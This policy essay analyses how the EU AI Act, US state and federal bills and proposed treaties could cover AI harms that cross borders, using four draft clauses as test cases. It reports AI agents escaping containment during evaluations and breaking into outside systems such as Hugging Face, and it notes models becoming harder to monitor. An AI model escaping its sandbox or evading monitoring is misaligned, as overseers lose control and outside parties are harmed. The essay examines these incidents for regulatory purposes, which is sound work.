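This view is plausible because two models were involved. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI was not testing it before release, and Article 2(8) doesn't excuse its part in the break-in. The unreleased model is harder to bring under the Act. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which gave "the broadest confirmed role" to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. If that model had acted alone, the easy argument for reporting would not have applied.

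Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because they use it only internally, and Matteo Pistillo has also argued that the Act can cover in-house use. Recital 97 offers some support for this view. It exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can apply when the internal process is essential to such a product or service. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat essential internal use as placing a model on the market.

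Suppose OpenAI's engineers use an unreleased model to write much of the code behind ChatGPT. The model is then arguably essential to a service that Europeans use, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks even though no customer can buy it. Andrš considers the question of whether the rules cover such internal models especially important for AI that builds its own successors, because companies often do that work in-house.

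This argument has two weaknesses. A recital explains a law's articles and can't create a duty that the articles exclude. Also, a model that has only been used in tests isn't essential to anything the company sells, so even a generous reading of Recital 97 might not cover a model that escapes during its first evaluation.

The Commission relies on a broader principle, telling Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this, since providers can be required to notify the Commission of a very large training run months before release.

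The Commission's view also avoids a timing problem. Suppose a company learns on 3 March that a model it is testing has broken into a hospital's computer systems, and plans to decide in June whether to release the model. Under the Code, a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due by 8 March. If the duty depended on release, the company could not know by then whether it had to report, and it could avoid the duty by deciding in June not to release the model.

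But a sensible result isn't proof that the law already says so. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. The arguments are stronger for some models than for others:

| Model that escapes | Argument for coverage | Strength |
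|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | Testing did not precede release | Strong |
| Unreleased, but essential to a product on sale in the EU | Recital 97 and the 2025 guidelines | Moderate |
| Under test and heading for release | The duties last for the model's whole life | Moderate |
| Research model that the company neither sells nor relies on | Systemic risk should always be subject to the rules | Weak |

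The Commission may be able to avoid the question by focusing on the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models on sale in the EU, and they must maintain adequate risk assessments and security for those models. If a developer repeatedly fails to contain its agents, the Commission has reason to doubt its assessments of its released models too. That argument wouldn't work against a developer that had released nothing.

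Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, which commits them to reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Pandit thinks these safeguards could include restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. Restricting internet access would have been more useful in July than any restriction on sales.

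### The Commission's inquiry

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites Euronews as reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents before the Commission sent its October requests, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the scientific panel that the Office's requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments that they can't break out of. The panel had met to discuss models that had escaped control.

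Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests to the two companies on the same day and noted that Virkkunen had urged developers to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. That advice would do little to prevent incidents like these, because the models escaped during tests.

The panel's members then helped write further questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. Uuk writes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

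The Commission's question about every breach of containment is probably the most important, because OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. Soares says the Act required it to. If the Commission agrees, it has already rejected the idea that incidents during testing fall entirely outside the Act.

By early December the inquiry had not become a formal case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exclusions. The reports do not name Google as a target.

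If the Commission imposes a fine, the companies will have a second defense. The duties on model providers took effect a year before the Commission's power to fine, which began only after both OpenAI incidents. OpenAI could argue that a fine for what happened in May or July would be retroactive. The Commission could answer that any weaknesses still present in August were a continuing breach. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce such fines, so a case could also settle whether the Act covers models being tested.

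Some politicians think the EU needs more willingness to act, not new powers. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and expertise. But he also wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible companies. The Commission said in September that it had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

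### What a ban in the EU does for everyone else

If the Commission orders a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU, people in Brazil, including attackers, can still use it. The order does not fully protect Europeans either. An outbreak could reach them from abroad, and agents that escape from a test in California can attack a computer in Lisbon whether or not the model is on sale in Portugal.

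Withdrawal is more useful as a threat. The company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If a fifth of its sales are in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it €4 billion in sales, nearly seven times as much. It might agree to contain its tests better to avoid this, which would protect people in every country its agents could reach. The threat is weaker if the company can replace the model. Pandit points out that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved to a different one.

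People outside the EU who benefit from this threat have no say in when the Commission uses it. Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks at EU level, and the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the EU was affected. If agents broke into only Kenyan companies, the AI Office would have less reason to spend its small staff's time on the case.

### Whether companies apply EU safeguards worldwide

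Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making one product for Europe and another for the rest of the world. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012. The effect requires a market too valuable to leave, strict rules, regulators able to enforce them, and a product that is expensive to make in different versions.

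To illustrate the last condition, suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it in the EU, and an EU safeguard would cost 5% of its earnings in each market where it uses the safeguard. Using the safeguard worldwide would cost 5. Using it only in the EU would cost 1, plus the expense of maintaining a second version. If the second version costs more than 4, the developer will use the safeguard worldwide. If the second version costs 2, the developer will use the safeguard only in the EU and save 2. It would leave the EU, and lose 20, only if both other choices cost more than 20.

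For AI models, the expense of a second version depends on where in the product the safeguard sits:

| Safeguard | Can a company limit it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Only by training another model |
| Training the model to refuse | With difficulty, by maintaining two versions |
| Protecting the model from theft | No, because a thief could copy it from any server |
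| Containing agents during tests | No, because the tests come before any sale |
| Filtering answers | Yes, by the user's location |
| Watching accounts for misuse | Yes |
| Checking users' ages | Yes |

The safeguards that are hard to apply only in Europe mostly concern theft, biological weapons and loss of control, where the harm can cross borders. Age checks mainly prevent harms that stay in one country, and each country can require its own. So the Brussels effect is likely to be strongest where other countries most need it. However, a company could switch off filters and account monitoring outside Europe, and these are among the main defenses against misuse of a model.

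Past evidence is mixed on whether companies apply EU rules outside the EU. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main privacy rights to customers around the world. That spring, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, so they were no longer covered by the GDPR. Apple put the USB-C charging port that the EU wanted on iPhones sold everywhere, since separate hardware is expensive. But when it opened the iPhone to rival app stores under another EU law, it did so only for users in the EU, since software can check where a customer is.

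AI companies have also kept products out of the EU market. Meta's license for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, withheld usage rights from people and companies based in the EU because the models could process images. Everyone else could download them. When a company withholds a product from the EU, the EU's rules don't make that product safer for people elsewhere.

In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted a Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act, particularly among large American companies selling high-risk systems. Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. For the most capable models, it is hard to separate the effect of EU law from what companies would have done anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, all before the Code of Practice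 existed. A company that applies its framework worldwide may be following its own policy, which the Code then made harder to abandon.

A better test would be a safeguard that a company adopted only after the AI Office demanded it. The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could provide one, since the Commission has asked what both companies changed after the incidents. But the Office could not easily tell whether its own questions, bad publicity or fear of another escape caused the changes.

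The EU also can't use its market power to influence a developer that doesn't want European customers. Like Clearview AI, such a company could ignore the Commission's orders and fines. Much of the risk from a contagious weapon depends on the least careful developer, which may not value the EU market. Virkkunen has said that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. According to Uuk, the EU is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

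## Choosing how to write the dividing line into a law or agreement

A rule for harms that cross borders has to describe them in terms a company can apply before anyone uses its product. The rule can depend on the size of the damage, what a model can do or how much computing went into it, what people use it for, or where the victims live. American states have passed laws of the first three kinds, and a group of experts has proposed the fourth for the UK.

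### By the size of the damage

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models, often called *frontier models*. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* mainly by size. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

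- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on where the victims live, and the size of a harm is a poor guide to whether it crosses borders. If a model helped a man in Los Angeles kill 60 of his neighbors with nerve gas, the harm would be catastrophic under SB 53 even though it all happened in the United States. If a gang abroad used a model to shut down hospital computers in Kenya and eight patients died, the harm would cross a border but be far too small to qualify as catastrophic.

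Even a much larger attack on Kenya might not count under SB 53, because the gang's members were directing the model. The law covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and lawyers could argue at length over whether the humans' remaining 10 to 20% amounted to meaningful oversight.

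The threshold of 50 people was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also used 100 deaths when the governor first signed it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the final version in March 2026, which brought some key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

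A law's wording about probability matters more than the number of deaths it specifies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier RAISE bill covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1 in 200 chance of contributing to a pandemic. That risk is foreseeable, and most people would call it material, but the pandemic is not a probable consequence. A law that requires harm to be probable would miss most of the dangers that worry other countries, because those dangers are unlikely but enormous.

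The phrase "single incident" also excludes harm that builds up over many smaller incidents. Thirty attacks that each do $40 million of damage add up to $1.2 billion, but none of them comes near the $1 billion threshold. A fixed dollar threshold protects rich countries better than poor ones. In a country with a $5 billion economy, damage would have to equal a fifth of annual output to reach it.

Coroners and insurers can check whether a disaster was large enough for the rule to apply only after it happens. Before then, the only figure is the developer's own forecast, and a developer that wants to avoid the rule can forecast 45 casualties instead of 55.

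A size test can also leave near misses unreported. SB 53 requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so California could have required a report only on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the US House of Representatives, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

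### By what a model can do or how much computing went into it

California's SB 53 combines its damage test with a test of computing power. A model is a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the EU presumes that the model is dangerous enough for its strictest rules, but SB 53 doesn't apply. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, so another 2 × 10^25 operations would bring the model under the law.

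The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first based its limit on computing spending but switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

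Anyone can check revenue against a company's accounts, but it is a poor measure of danger. In California, a start-up that raised $3 billion, spent $2 billion of it on training and earned $100 million a year would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require one, because its threshold is $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing would fall below both laws' revenue limits.

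California's threshold, like the EU's, applies before anyone uses a model and is fairly easy to check, but it does not cover small specialist models. As training methods improve, models as dangerous as those it now covers will also fall below it.

The FRONTIER Act would make this worse, since it lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. SB 53 has a better mechanism, which requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The state legislature would still have to pass any change.

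A law can also define the dangerous ability directly, as SB 53 does with "expert-level assistance". This matches the danger more closely than a computing threshold does, but it is harder to verify and easier to dispute. SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't defend itself by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. But the developer could argue that every fact its model gave an attacker was in some textbook, even though much of what helps a novice is the model picking the right facts and explaining why an experiment failed.

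Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outsiders to check developers, through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, finds the law very similar to those in California and New York apart from its audits. From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

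The auditor in Illinois checks whether the company complied, so a company whose framework tolerates too much risk could pass every year. The FRONTIER Act would add a tougher check for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Federally licensed organizations would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

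### By use or sector

Colorado's law regulates decisions companies make with AI. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, which would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination. Industry objected, the state delayed the law, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, it covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, health care, education and government services, among others. Companies must tell people when they use one. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. That person can ask for corrections to personal data and for a human review "to the extent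 commercially reasonable".

A test based on how an AI system is used covers a biased hiring tool however small its model is, and the employer knows at once whether the law applies. It misses a model that could help someone make a virus, because nobody sells models for that purpose. Companies can try to evade the test by arguing that a score did not materially influence a recruiter's choice.

Rejected applicants can help with enforcement because they learn that software was involved, but each applicant sees only one decision, and discrimination is a pattern across many. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Without those tests, finding patterns falls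 mainly to Colorado's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law. Through the end of 2029, the attorney general must give companies a chance to fix violations before penalizing them.

### By where the damage lands

The closest thing to an explicit cross-border test comes from a 2024 meeting of experts at Oxford, held while the UK government was developing a bill on frontier AI. The group suggested that the law should cover a company if its systems could do "substantial and foreseeable" harm in the UK, according to *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024).

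Under this clause, an American company with no British customers could have duties in Britain if its model could help someone attack the country. The EU's AI Act doesn't go that far. The group saw the clause as a backstop. The UK would normally rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. That is sensible, given how little European regulators have collected in fines from Clearview AI.

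On its own, the clause doesn't separate harms that cross borders from harms that stay in one country. An American hiring tool that turns away British applicants also has substantial and foreseeable effects on the UK, but Britain can stop that by regulating British employers. The proposed bill would have avoided the problem by covering only frontier models. A general law would need a second condition, that the affected country could not have prevented the harm through its own rules.

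The clause also doesn't cover harm that a country's companies cause only abroad. If a British company's model helped attackers in Kenya and did no harm to Britain, the UK would have no duty to act. Adding the words "or any other country" would fix this, but British taxpayers would then pay for safeguards that protect foreigners, and few governments volunteer for that. The UK might accept it if other countries agreed to protect Britain in return.

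A developer could evade the test by never checking its model for dangerous abilities, because it might then foresee no harm. The clause should therefore cover harms that a competent evaluation would have revealed. Determining after an attack whether the clause applies takes cooperation between countries, because the victims' government knows where the damage occurred, but usually only the developer has the logs that link the attack to its model.

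### The same dispute inside the United States

American states face a version of this problem with each other. If a California company's model helped start an epidemic, people in Ohio would fall ill despite having no say in California's rules. If employers in Denver use biased hiring software, most of the victims live in Colorado. One line of economic reasoning assigns each task to the lowest level of government that covers the people it benefits or burdens. By that reasoning, the federal government should regulate models that could help start an epidemic, and the states should regulate hiring software.

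Parts of the federal government's position fit that division. In March 2026 the White House recommended a national law that would bar states from regulating AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The law would still let states enforce general child-protection laws.

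But the recommendations would also stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law. That covers the attacker with a virus, so states would lose their power over the clearest cross-border harm, and no federal law yet fills the gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describe several of the main federal moves:

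| Date | Federal action | State laws it would affect | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Nearly all AI laws | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | In force, through lawsuits and limits on broadband grants |
| 20 March 2026 | White House recommendations | Laws on AI development, and burdens on lawful use | Advice to Congress |
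| 4 June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Laws on AI development, for three years | The FRONTIER Act followed from the same sponsors |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Laws like Colorado's that conflict with federal rules | The FTC asked for public comments |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier developers | In committee, while one sponsor rewrites the clause on state laws |

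An executive order can't cancel a state law, but it can direct federal officials to sue states or withhold some grants. Similarly, EPIC argues against the FTC's proposal on the grounds that the agency has no authority to override states.

These executive actions have extended well into domestic harms. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined the case. It argued that preventing unequal outcomes would in effect force companies to take race, sex and religion into account, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This is a dispute about what counts as fair, which is normally a reason to let each place decide for itself. The case over what remains of the law continues.

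The industry's case for one national rulebook rests on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that, about 94%, is extra tax revenue that would arrive only if companies adopted AI faster as a result, and the association chose its own assumptions about adoption. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how much fifty sets of hiring rules would cost vendors, though they would certainly cost something.

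The FRONTIER Act divides the work between federal and state governments more carefully. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over what state agencies buy. California, New York and Illinois would lose much of their frontier laws, but Colorado could still regulate its employers. A proposal from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office would similarly override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

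Even this clause draws a line that could move depending on how courts read it. The summary refers to "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting", and it is unclear whether "catastrophic-risk" applies to the whole list or only to transparency. If it applies only to transparency, the clause might also override a state law requiring developers to report injuries to hospital patients. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that courts could apply the clause to patient and consumer safety in this way. It also objects that the clause would override state laws immediately, while the federal system of outside checks would take years to build.

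On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the clause to a federal *floor*, which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law and override weaker ones. A floor suits harms that cross state lines because it raises the standard in the least careful state, and Ohio loses no safety if California is stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws already amount to a national standard, because developers operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

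Under a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective, and that isn't always obvious. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, while the federal law required audits and allowed more time for reports. A court that compared the laws as a whole could reasonably pick either. If it compared them requirement by requirement, companies would have to follow the stricter rule on each, meeting the state's deadline and undergoing the federal audits. Trahan's office has not yet released the full text.

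Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes.

### Limiting international agreements to harms that cross borders

Several proposals would apply a similar division between countries. One is to agree on *red lines*, things that no developer anywhere may do or let a model do. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* reports that leading American and Chinese scientists agree on red lines against models that replicate or improve themselves, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to reach an agreement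 by the end of 2026. A few weeks before that deadline, the EU is still trying to start talks. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three campaign groups have asked EU leaders to support it.

A short list is easier to agree on than a general law, but these items need work before a lawyer could use them. Nearly every capable model can give some help with weapons, since it can explain chemistry, so a red line has to specify how much help is too much. Governments also carry out cyberattacks. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and other countries would probably demand a similar exception. Such an exception would leave out some of the most damaging attacks on other countries.

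Some advocates also go beyond harms that cross borders. The Future of Life Institute describes AI risks in general as "transboundary" and lists bias and job losses alongside weapons of mass destruction. A treaty based on that view would have to cover fair hiring, where countries disagree most and have the least need to cooperate. Dennis and colleagues found only lower or mixed benefits from international action on bias.

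One objection to limiting agreements this way is that it pushes everyday harms aside. Biased software, sexual deepfakes and faulty benefits systems are hurting people now, while a pandemic that starts with a chatbot may never happen. Diplomats and regulators have limited time, and what they discuss at summits affects what governments pay for at home. A government with no AI experts gains little from hearing that biased hiring is its own responsibility. Large companies may also prefer talks about distant catastrophes to rules on the products they sell today.

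Leaving a harm to national law doesn't mean it is less important. Countries mostly punish murder under their own laws because those laws work. Portugal can already act against employers who discriminate in hiring, while a worldwide treaty on the same problem would take years to negotiate and would probably end up vague. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which covers human rights and democracy, is a treaty on harms that mostly stay within one country, and it leaves each country wide freedom over how to meet its obligations.

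This reply is convincing only if governments regulate the everyday harms, and their recent record is poor. The EU has put off its high-risk rules until December 2027, and Colorado has replaced duties to assess discrimination with duties to notify people. The objection is therefore strongest as a complaint that governments neglect these harms at home, which a broader treaty would not necessarily fix.

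A narrow agreement can still avoid worsening the neglect of harms it doesn't cover. It can state that it doesn't limit national laws on those harms, much as the FRONTIER Act preserves state laws on deployers. It can also provide money and shared tests to countries that lack their own experts.

### Four clauses and four cases

Trying out draft clauses on particular cases shows where each approach fails. The four clauses below are simplified illustrations.

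- *Size.* A developer must assess and reduce any foreseeable risk that its model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- *Capability.* A developer must not release a model, or use it internally, if it gives novices much more help with biological weapons or cyberattacks than they could get without AI, until an independent evaluator confirms that the safeguards work.
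- *Use.* Anyone who sells or uses an AI system that influences hiring decisions, or that guides the treatment of patients, must test it for errors and discrimination before use and every year afterwards.
- *Cross-border.* A developer must assess and reduce any risk that a competent evaluation would reveal of serious harm to people in a country that could not prevent the harm by regulating how people there use the model.

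In the first case, the Portuguese supermarket chain's hiring tool scores Brazilian diplomas too low. In the second, a fault in software that guides surgeons' instruments injures 70 patients in five countries over a year, one operation at a time. In the third, a gang abroad uses a leading model to shut down Kenyan hospitals, causing eight deaths and $30 million in damage. In the fourth, tests show that a leading model raises novices' success rate at a harmless stand-in for growing a virus from 20% to 45%.

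| Case | Size | Capability | Use | Cross-border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | No | No | Yes | No |
| Faulty hospital device | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack on Kenya | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Help with a virus | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The size clause covers only the virus. Removing the words "in a single incident" would make it cover the hospital device, because 70 injuries exceed the limit of 50. But the clause would then treat a series of ordinary product faults as a catastrophe, and it would still not cover the hiring tool, which injures nobody, or the attack on Kenya.

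The use clause covers the hospital device only because it mentions treatment. Colorado's list includes health care, but only for decisions about people, such as whether a patient gets a service. Software that shows a surgeon where an instrument is might not make that kind of decision, so a drafter who copied Colorado's wording could unintentionally leave out the device.

The capability and cross-border clauses cover the same cases in the table but differ in others. If foreigners use a model to manipulate an election, only the cross-border clause applies, because the capability clause lists only biological weapons and cyberattacks. If a Japanese developer's model helps a Japanese gang hack a Japanese bank, the capability clause applies, but the cross-border clause applies only if the same ability also threatens people abroad. It nearly always would, so in practice the two clauses would bind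 mostly the same developers.

The clauses differ more in how easily a company can dispute them. After the attack on Kenya, the developer might say that the hospitals should have had better security. That would not matter under the cross-border clause, which depends only on whether Kenya could have prevented the harm by regulating how people there used the model. It could not have, because the gang was elsewhere. But a regulator would have to establish this in every new case. Under the capability clause, the regulator needs one set of test results, which it can have before the model is released.

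A workable law would therefore base developers' duties on the capability clause, and those of vendors, employers and hospitals on the use clause. Together, the two clauses cover all four cases. The cross-border clause could then determine which dangers the government must report to other countries or bring under an international agreement. The size limit would help set deadlines, since an incident that threatens thousands of people needs a report within hours.

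OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are a harder fifth case because they escaped during an evaluation. The capability clause covers internal use, which improves on rules that begin when a product reaches the market. But it requires an evaluation before the developer may use the model, and that evaluation could itself allow an escape. The clause needs one more sentence requiring the developer to isolate the model from outside networks until the evaluator has finished, and to report any escape to the government of every country it reaches.
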